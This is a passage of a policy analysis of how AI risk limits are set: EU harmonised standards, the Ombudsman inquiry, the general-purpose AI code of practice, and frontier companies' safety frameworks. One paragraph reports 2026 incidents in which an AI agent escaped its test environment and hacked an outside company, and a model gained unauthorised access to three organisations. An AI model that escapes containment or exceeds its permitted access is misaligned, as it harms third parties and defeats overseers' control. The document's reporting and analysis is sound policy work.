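The argument from expertise is convincing for much of the work. Someone who has built a credit-scoring system will know which tests reveal errors and which ones a company could pass without improving anything. A committee without such people might demand records that no system can produce. But this knowledge gives developers no special claim to decide how many errors are acceptable.

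The argument about users is weaker because it assumes that a standard is meant only for the companies that apply it. The Act also exists to protect the people on whom companies use their systems. For example, a job applicant who never reads the standard for recruitment software may still be rejected because of it.

### A complaint about closed doors

Corporate Europe Observatory objected to the committee's secrecy as well as its membership. JTC 21 did not publish its members' affiliations, its minutes or its working documents. CEN and CENELEC tell participants not to pass working documents to outsiders, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what unless the official minutes record it or the person consents.

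The group first put its concerns to the Commission. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said that transparency was a key principle of standardisation and that the code of conduct bound all participants to it. It also said that the Commission was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In May 2025 the group asked for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in August that it held neither.

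By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In its complaint of 16 July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK), the group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and do more to balance the interests represented. It based these requests on the rules on membership and conflicts of interest that already apply to the Commission's own expert groups.

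Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September with a letter headed *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the Commission's denial of responsibility was hard to reconcile with the court's rulings. She added that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices", not only technical ones, about the right level of safety and protection for fundamental rights. She asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect its documents, including a list of the committee's members with their employers.

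### How the Commission defended itself

In its answer of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is applied. They attended meetings, explained the law and commented on drafts, but did not write the text or vote. The standards bodies also had to report to the Commission every six months on its request, including on how they had helped different groups take part.

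The Commission rejected most of the proposed transparency rules for three main reasons. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the public's right to see finished standards does not extend to drafts and minutes. It also argued that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Finally, it argued that the rules for expert groups would not suit a standards committee, because requiring members to have no conflict of interest would exclude every company that makes AI systems.

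The argument about legal effect is sound as far as the court's ruling goes, but it does not address the practical problem. By the time the Commission cites a standard, the committee has made its choices, and outsiders who see only the final text cannot tell which alternatives it rejected or who argued against them. Members of the public can comment on the finished draft, but without knowing what compromises lie behind it. The IASB, by contrast, debates its accounting rules in public meetings and posts the letters it receives.

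The commercial argument rests on standards bodies' income from selling standards. Fortuna wrote that the 2024 ruling could put a brake on this "lucrative business". Giving away complete drafts might well reduce sales, but publishing a list of members and their employers would have no obvious effect, since learning where a standard's authors work would not stop anyone from buying it. The Commission said only that the effect on the standards bodies' business model "would have to be assessed".

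The most important demand is that standard-setters disclose conflicts of interest, which would not exclude engineers employed by AI companies as a ban on conflicts would. ACGIH shows why disclosure matters, because for years nobody outside its committee could see that employees of Dow and DuPont were drafting limits for their employers' chemicals.

Some secrecy has advantages. Negotiators may concede more readily if their remarks will not be published, and a small company may share a useful test only if its rivals cannot quote the discussion. The committee could therefore keep individual remarks confidential while publishing its agendas, decisions and membership.

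The Commission did not know who employed the experts, which also weakens its claim to monitor the work closely. On the platform that JTC 21 uses, it could see only which national body had appointed each expert. Its officials probably knew many of the experts from meetings, but without a record of employers they could hardly check whether one company had people in several national delegations.

### No maladministration, and a request for more transparency

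In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho wrote that the Commission's answer had clarified how officials monitored the work and encouraged wider participation. But she considered transparency unresolved. The court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She called a meeting with the Commission to ask whether it had the legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

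Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three grounds for finding no maladministration: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it would meaningfully review the substance of the standards before approving them, and it was working to involve more of civil society. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

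Two days later, the European Ombudsman's office announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The headline refers to the Ombudsman's suggestions, which she cannot force the Commission to follow. The formal finding did not go against the Commission. It concerns how the Commission supervised CEN and CENELEC, because the Ombudsman can investigate EU institutions but not private associations. It is not a finding that CEN and CENELEC's own procedures were open enough.

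Hennessy and Mügge, who conducted ten interviews and many informal conversations with officials and lobbyists, describe ways the Commission can intervene, from persuasion in meetings to cutting funds or withdrawing a body's authority. The Commission already attaches reporting duties to its requests for standards, and a duty to publish members' affiliations might be a modest addition. Hennessy and Mügge also warn that heavy intervention could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole. If officials steer the drafting too closely, the standards lose the independence that was one reason for delegating them. The IASB had a similar problem in 2008, when it gave way to the EU. Requiring a committee to say who its members are does not threaten its independence, though, because it does not dictate what the committee writes.

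De Cooman objects to the procedure because nobody can ask the Court of Justice to annul a harmonised standard directly, as they could an act of an EU institution. The standard is part of EU law, but a private association wrote it. Earlier rulings allowed the EU to delegate wide discretion only where courts could review how it was used. De Cooman concludes that the system stands on "shaky constitutional grounds". That judgement may be too severe about the Commission's control, since the Ombudsman found the Commission's review meaningful. It is stronger on what happens after a standard is cited, when Parliament and governments can object but a citizen cannot.

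On throughput, JTC 21 does well at letting outsiders comment and has a public authority checking its work, but it does badly at showing people who wrote a standard and why.

### Late drafts and an official review

There has been little output to judge. In February 2026 the Commission had cited no standards under the AI Act and said it was concerned by the delay. It was considering guidance to fill the gap. It did not yet plan to write its own rules, which the Act calls common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

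The standards bodies' technical boards had already tried to speed up the work in October 2025, when they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measures exceptional, says that the boards consulted the organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, and gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target. The plan made sense for drafts that a large committee had failed to finish, but it moved decisions to a smaller group, and the experts who are already active are likely to be those whose employers give them time for the work.

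Some of the delay came from the quality of the drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and found problems with the level of technical detail, the fit between standards, and the scope of each one. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should give the same result when repeated, and it should avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably. These conditions help explain why drafting was hard. A drafter can meet them all for the strength of a cable, but they conflict for fairness, because any precise test of fairness interprets what the law means by it.

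Gornet found that standards bodies were dealing with this difficulty by "playing it safe" and keeping their texts general. The experts she interviewed were technical specialists under pressure to deliver good standards on time, and the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of them. She expected the main standard, on the trustworthiness of AI, to repeat existing ethical and legal requirements without specifying how companies should meet them. She completed her thesis in March 2025, so later drafts of the standards may have improved.

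### Two meanings of risk

The committee might have saved time by adopting an international standard. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023 as a standard for managing an organisation's use of AI. The European Commission examined whether it could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system and ruled that it could not, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

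The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, and that effect may be good or bad. Suppose a bank's lending software wrongly refuses 200 reliable customers a year. If the bank loses €50 of profit on each, the error costs it €10,000 a year, and a bank managing risks to its own objectives would sensibly decide against a €100,000 repair. Under the Act's definition, the relevant harm is to the 200 people who could not borrow for a car or a home. Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001 are also meant to consider effects on individuals and society, so a careful bank could reach the same answer under the standard as under the Act, but it would be relying on its own judgement of how much those people matter.

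The episode is evidence that public review can work. The standard had worldwide support and respectable technical credentials, but it would have let companies manage risk largely from their own point of view, and officials answerable to elected politicians refused to accept it as proof of compliance. Their objection concerned purpose, a question that experts in management systems have no special authority to settle.

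### If the standard does not set the limit

The Act requires a provider to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". De Cooman argues that standards may explain how to assess that risk but must not determine how much of it is acceptable.

The case law shows why a numerical limit on bias would be controversial. The Court of Justice has often judged whether a rule disadvantages women by comparing how many men and women it favours. According to De Cooman, it has treated a gap of 8.5% as insignificant and one of 50% as significantly high, but has never set a threshold between them. If JTC 21 wrote that recruitment software may favour men by up to 10 percentage points, it would be deciding how much discrimination employers may practise.

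This is a good reason to keep the number out of the standard, but someone still has to choose it. Suppose two companies sell recruitment software and follow a standard that requires them to measure the gap between men and women, record it, try to reduce it and have a manager approve what is left. One manager approves a gap of 3 points and the other approves 12. Both companies can claim the presumption of conformity that comes with following the standard. The choice has passed from a committee with at least some union and consumer representatives to a manager whose employer makes money from the product.

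Gornet proposes narrower standards, each for a particular use of AI, because one rule covering every sector can hardly be precise. Separate standards for lending and recruitment would help with measurement, since the relevant errors differ. De Cooman's objection would remain, however, because setting a limit for recruitment software alone would still be a decision about discrimination. The better solution is for a public authority to set the limit and for the standard to specify how to measure it. The Act already allows the Commission to write common specifications where standards do too little to protect fundamental rights. Those specifications would have to go through a public process, and voters could at least hold someone responsible for the limit.

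De Cooman thinks it is too early to say whether the AI standards will have output legitimacy, but he doubts that they will be the most effective way to protect fundamental rights. He accepts that standards work well for making products compatible, but their record on safety is mixed. In one scandal, a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade that EU law required, and a German certification body had approved them. The implants affected about 40,000 women in France and 400,000 worldwide. The requirement was adequate, but the checks on whether the company obeyed it failed.

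Checks on AI will often be lighter still, because most providers assess themselves. A company could falsely declare that it follows a standard, and De Cooman points out that a market surveillance authority can test the system only if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. A regulator with access to the records could at least count the harms, for example by comparing how often lending software refuses reliable customers before and after a standard takes effect. This would give useful results within a year or two.

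## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

JTC 21's standards will cover AI built for particular purposes, such as recruitment. Another part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The heaviest duties fall on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come with the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), this threshold covered every leading model in July 2025. The Commission can add models below the threshold if they are equally capable.

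A company whose model poses systemic risks must test the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. ASIS International reports that the Commission's examples of systemic risk include making it easier to develop biological weapons. But the AI Act gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, long before any harmonised standard could be ready, so the Act provided for a code of practice in the meantime. The Act required the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, to help develop the code with companies, officials, academics and civil society. The Commission chose independent experts to draft it so that the companies it would bind did not write it.

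The code is more public in origin than the other rules described so far. Elected legislators wrote the duties, and a public authority chose the drafters. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was adequate. It is private in that the drafters served as individuals, companies choose whether to sign, and each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

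Companies have good reasons to sign the code. The European Commission promises in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard does, and the code's opening objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

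### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

In September 2024, the AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs from among people who had applied to take part, choosing them for their expertise and independence. Nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

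About 1,000 participants joined four working groups. The drafters published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline. Participants could comment on each draft in writing, and did so for the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) through an online survey that closed on 30 March.

The AI Office also invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which had counted JTC 21's members, and the German group LobbyControl complained that this gave large technology companies a structural advantage. They said that other participants in the larger meetings mostly typed questions into an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. When the Commission set up the process, it justified the workshops by saying that developers were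 the code's main addressees and that it would share the minutes with the other participants.

The Commission gave a similar reason for the companies' large role in JTC 21. Here too, developers' expertise is a reason to consult them closely on testing, but not a reason to give them better access when the chairs decide which dangers the code should cover.

The list of systemic risks that companies must address changed during the drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination. The final text has four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is now one of the examples companies must draw on when they consider what other risks their models might pose. The workshops may not have influenced this change, since a drafter could sensibly reserve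 the strictest process for catastrophes. But the people who lost most from it had less opportunity to argue against it.

### Each company draws its own line

The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. Under the first, a company writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk. Under the fourth, the company must "describe and justify" how it will determine whether each risk is acceptable, and may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria.

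The code restricts the form of those criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define tiers, or levels of danger, that meet three conditions:

- They refer to what the model can do. They may also refer to its tendencies or to estimates of risk.
- They are measurable.
- At least one tier is higher than any the model has reached.

The last condition ensures that a company still has higher tiers left on its scale when its model improves. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. When it applies the criteria, it must add a safety margin for problems such as tests underestimating the model's capabilities or users getting around safeguards.

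The code does not specify where a tier lies, how large the margin is, how many expected deaths are too many or what chance of mass death a company may impose. It does give figures for other matters. It describes the outside hackers a company should protect its model against as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If a model's involvement leads to someone's death, the company must report it within ten days of learning of that involvement.

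This omission can be defended. The nine experts who drafted the code had no better claim than the ICRP's members to choose a tolerable-risk level for the whole public, and they had less evidence. A level chosen in 2025 might also have suited later models badly. But the drafters gave the choice to companies that earn money by releasing models, and those companies have an even weaker claim to make it. The drafters could have required each company to apply a level set by a public authority, as De Cooman's argument about bias in recruitment software would suggest.

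CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sees a benefit in making companies define their criteria in advance, because they cannot then adjust their risk tolerance when a valuable model is ready for release. This does constrain companies, but they may still revise their frameworks if they record how and why, and if the revised version is still "state-of-the-art". A company that wanted to loosen a tier would therefore not need the AI Office's permission, but it would have to explain the change to the Office, which most companies would rather avoid.

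Tiers based on capability can also hide the most important choice, which is how much risk to accept. AIGI (2025), a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept", and suggests that tiers could reflect the harm a system is expected to cause. The code makes that optional. A company must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it can express the estimate as a word such as "moderate" and set its tiers entirely by test results. It would then have chosen a tolerable level of risk without writing it down.

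### From a biological threat to a release

Suppose a company has trained a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The code would take it through these steps:

| Step | What the code requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Treat biological weapons as a systemic risk, whatever the company thinks of the danger | Which attack scenarios to study |
| Analyse | Gather outside information, test the model, work out how an attack could happen, and estimate its probability and severity | Which advanced methods to use, and whether to give the estimate in numbers or words |
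| Compare | Apply measurable capability tiers with a safety margin | Where each tier lies and how wide the margin is |
| Decide | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable; otherwise add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again | Whether the model meets the criteria |
| Report | Give the AI Office a detailed justification and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | How to make the case |
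| Monitor | Watch for misuse after release, give outside evaluators free access, and update the report if the justification weakens | How many evaluators to admit, and which ones |

The tests could include a trial of whether untrained people do better at a laboratory task with the model's help. The company normally has to involve independent evaluators before release, or explain why an exception applies. After release, evaluators must have access to a version with the fewest safeguards, and the company may not normally delay their findings by more than 30 working days. These are strong rules for measuring a capability, and a company that cheated on its tests would run a fair risk of exposure.

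The code's requirements do not prevent honest companies from reaching opposite decisions. Imagine two companies whose models would each raise the yearly probability of an attack killing 10,000 people by 1 in 5,000, which adds two expected deaths a year. The first company tolerates an increase of up to 1 in 10,000, and the second up to 1 in 1,000. The first must add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second may release its model. Both could follow the code if they justified their criteria.

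The code mentions the people exposed to these risks mainly as sources of information. Companies may use interviews, surveys and community consultations to study how models affect people, but no provision requires companies to ask anyone how much risk is tolerable. A company must tell the AI Office whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, but it may report that none do.

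### What the AI Office may reject

The AI Office does not approve models before release. It receives an unredacted copy of a company's framework within five working days of the company adopting it, and a report on each model by the day the model goes on the market. The full report may arrive up to 15 working days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly supplies its reasons for proceeding. The public could therefore use a model for three weeks before the Office sees the full report.

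The Office could easily fault a company for some failures, such as having no tier for biological weapons, defining its tiers too vaguely to measure, leaving out the safety margin, or releasing a model that the company's own criteria ruled out.

The AI Office would have more difficulty with a framework that met every formal condition but tolerated too much risk. The code gives the Office grounds to object. A company's criteria must be "appropriate", the company must show that those criteria keep the risk acceptable, and following the code does not prove that it has complied with the Act. If an evaluation raised serious concerns, the Office could also order safeguards or take the model off the market. But the company could fairly object that neither the Act nor the code specifies how much risk it may tolerate. The Office would then have to choose a level during the dispute, probably with a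 popular product already on sale.

The code's own standards may not help much. It defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept among themselves, and the state of the art as whatever goes beyond that. Such standards would expose a company that tolerated much more risk than its peers, but not an industry in which every company tolerated too much. Roach and Rappaport found a similar problem with ACGIH's exposure limits, which were more closely related to what industry already achieved than to harm.

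### Who signed

Euronews reported 26 signatories in early August 2025, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either. A company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it has met the Act's duties. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign a supposedly voluntary document. The accusation is partly right, because a company that stays out gives up a cheaper and more predictable way to comply. This pressure to sign also makes the code harder to abandon than a forest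 label.

Signatories gained another channel to the regulator in January 2026, when a taskforce chaired by the AI Office met for the first time. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined and that the taskforce's work includes guidance on the code. Much of the safety chapter depends on words such as "appropriate", so whoever helps interpret them influences how strict the chapter is.

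### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The unit responsible for evaluating models has 36 people, which is small for the task (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

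The EU's enforcement powers took effect just after two developers that had signed the code had accidents during testing. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the first incident from a company's blog post.

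The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents but the Office found them insufficient. By late November the Office had asked both companies for more information, including how many breaches had occurred, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

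The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Constantin cites lawyers who think the exemption puts such tests beyond the AI Office's powers. The code is broader, since signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. If the lawyers are right, the Office may be unable to punish a company that breaks those promises before release, even though a badly contained model can already do damage by then.

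What companies report is also difficult to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Office has the legal power to test a model itself, but it will need enough skilled people to do so regularly.

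### Advice from scientists and from everyone else

The Scientific Panel is one of two new bodies that advise the Commission on enforcement. Its members, independent experts appointed in June 2026, can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The panel contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On 23 November it discussed what work to do on several dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control.

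The Advisory Forum represents commercial and non-commercial interests, and on 16 November it elected a co-chair for each. One came from a Portuguese AI company and the other from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* records that members discussed AI companions and AI agents as topics the AI Office might want advice on.

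These bodies could divide the work sensibly, with the panel judging whether companies' tests detect dangerous abilities and the forum advising on how much danger is tolerable. So far the AI Office does not seem to have asked the forum for that advice, and neither body can make a company change its criteria.

### Input, throughput and output

The code's input legitimacy varies by decision. Elected politicians decided that companies must control systemic risk, and governments had a part in endorsing the code, which gives it a better democratic foundation than ACGIH or the ICRP has. But the thousand participants could only comment, and the companies set the tolerable-risk level themselves. The code's input legitimacy is very poor on that decision, where the public has the strongest claim to a say.

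The code's throughput legitimacy is fairly good. The writers put their names to the text and published their drafts, while at least one of JTC 21 and ACGIH does not do both. Companies must give their reasons to a public authority, which can now punish them. The developers' workshops and the limited information that reaches the public count against the process. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove commercially sensitive details.

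The code's output legitimacy is largely unproven. Most of the leading American developers signed, but important competitors did not. The accidents of 2026 show that signing the code did not ensure safe testing, although they happened before the Commission could fine anyone. A decade without a biological incident would be weak evidence that the companies' limits on biological risk were strict enough. However, the AI Office holds the signatories' complete frameworks, so it could compare them and publish how much risk each company appears to accept.

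## Frontier AI companies and their industry forum

The EU code requires each company to have a framework for deciding how much risk to accept, but the largest developers were writing these frameworks before the code existed. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. More than a dozen companies had followed by June 2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry association.

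These private documents also influence the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes them as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. A company that writes a framework may therefore be helping to draft its own regulation, much as chemical companies did when they advised ACGIH.

### How a company sets a threshold

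Under most frameworks, a company first assesses whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

Companies answer the first question with a capability threshold. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found such thresholds in nine companies' policies in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that they are popular because they are a compromise between limits on computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and limits on the probability and severity of harm, which measure danger directly but are hard to estimate reliably.

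Companies answer the second question, about tolerable risk, in much vaguer terms. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Neither phrase contains a number of deaths or a probability.

Companies must also choose what to compare a new model with. Suppose an amateur had a 1% chance of making a weapon with the help available in 2023, models already on sale have raised that to 4%, and a new model would raise it to 5%. The amateur's chance would then be five times what it was in 2023, but only a quarter higher than it is with the models already on sale.

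The Frontier Model Forum warns that comparing a new model's risk with present risk can lead to "risk creep". If ten models each add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a disaster, each passes a test that allows an increase of 2 in 10,000, but together they add 1 in 1,000. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it can hold back a careful company while a careless one sells a similar model. The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open.

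### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Forum's *Membership* page lists these six members. To join, a company must support the Forum financially for at least three years, show a record of safety work and be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, a condition that a patients' group or a university could not meet.

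The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit of the type that American tax law reserves for business associations. According to its *Our mission* page, it does not lobby, it is funded by fees from member companies, and its operating board is made up of representatives of those companies. Its income was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The report lists six board members, one from each company. At least four worked in policy or public affairs, so the board represents the companies' interests more clearly than their laboratories' expertise.

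Outsiders have no vote in the Forum. When Anthropic and the other founders announced it, they promised an advisory board to help guide its strategy, but the annual report mentions only the operating board. Outside scientists attend workshops, and anyone may send comments. In November 2026 the Forum published a system for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. It rates how much a jailbreak unlocks and how easily people can find and use it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the system to the scores that security specialists already give to software flaws. In *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Forum invites comments until 21 December 2026 and says it will review them "in consultation with our members".

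The Forum has done useful work on measurement. Its founding members and philanthropic donors paid for a $12 million research fund, which supported a 322-question test on practical problems in virology. Its members also agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum's work on thresholds mostly describes what its members already do. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that thresholds show when a model needs closer inspection or stronger safeguards. Three months later, the Forum reported a consensus that a model crosses an important threshold if it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. The Forum did not define "significantly" and acknowledged that each developer would have to use its own judgement.

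The Forum openly acknowledges the limits of its authority. In June 2025 it wrote that questions about acceptable risk involve "democratic decision-making", and that answering them requires public debate and "appropriate governance structures". Its own board is not such a structure, and its members meanwhile continue to answer these questions for themselves.

### One danger in three frameworks

Weapons that a person with little training could make are the best subject for comparison, because the Forum collected its members' thresholds for such weapons in May 2025.

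| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, May 2025 | "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors | "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" |
| Harm in question | Obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties |
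| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No year stated |

The three thresholds are similar, but they could give different results for the same model. One company could decide that "significantly" means doubling an amateur's chance of success, while another could require a tenfold increase.

All three companies make the decision internally. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the board and the trust must approve it. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a group of senior staff advised the company's leadership,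 which made the decision, and the board could reverse it. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, plans for dealing with a model near a threshold went to internal councils for approval.

The companies can also change their thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, proposed changes went through the same staff group and leadership as other decisions under the framework. Google revises its own framework.

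The published reasons for revisions vary in detail. OpenAI said that its April 2025 revision would focus on the most important risks and clarify what counted as sufficient safeguards. Google said that its September 2025 revision drew on experience with earlier versions and on talks with outside experts. Anthropic keeps a log of every change. In May 2026 it rewrote its higher biological threshold, which covers weapons that do not yet exist. A model now crosses this threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and so help the team cause a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic's (2026) one-line explanation was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". Readers cannot tell from this whether the new threshold is easier or harder to cross.

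### When the limit depends on rivals

Anthropic made its largest change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. According to GovAI, the first version had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The May 2025 version still allowed release only if a model was well short of the threshold or the required safeguards were ready. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do, and states that the company "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

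Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful company loses its influence. This is a serious argument because, as the example of 20 companies showed, one company outside a strict limit can account for most of the remaining risk. But the same argument would justify every company in continuing if each expected the others to continue.

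Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more open. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post about the change, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments". Karnofsky adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. This is a fair reading of the earlier policy, but it means the earlier promise protected the public less than it seemed to.

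OpenAI and Google similarly allowed for their safeguards to depend on what other developers did. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI had to acknowledge the change publicly, confirm that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep stronger protection than the rival. Google wrote that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted them too.

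### The case for letting companies decide

The companies' strongest argument is that they have the models and know them best. They can test a model during training, months before a regulator sees it, and they employ many of the people who know how to run such tests. Their staff can also examine confidential details that the companies would hesitate to give to outsiders.

The companies can also act quickly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares company frameworks with international risk management standards, describes the frameworks as agile. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, whereas OSHA kept its 1971 limit for toluene for more than 40 years. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

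Speed does not always favour safety, however. In a July 2026 update, Anthropic made two changes that needed no outside agreement. The first narrowed its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, so that a model would not cross it merely by preventing progress from slowing. Anthropic explained this change at some length, and the reasoning is defensible because the threshold is supposed to detect self-reinforcing progress. The second change was that Anthropic now guarantees a fully unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance.

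### What happened in 2026

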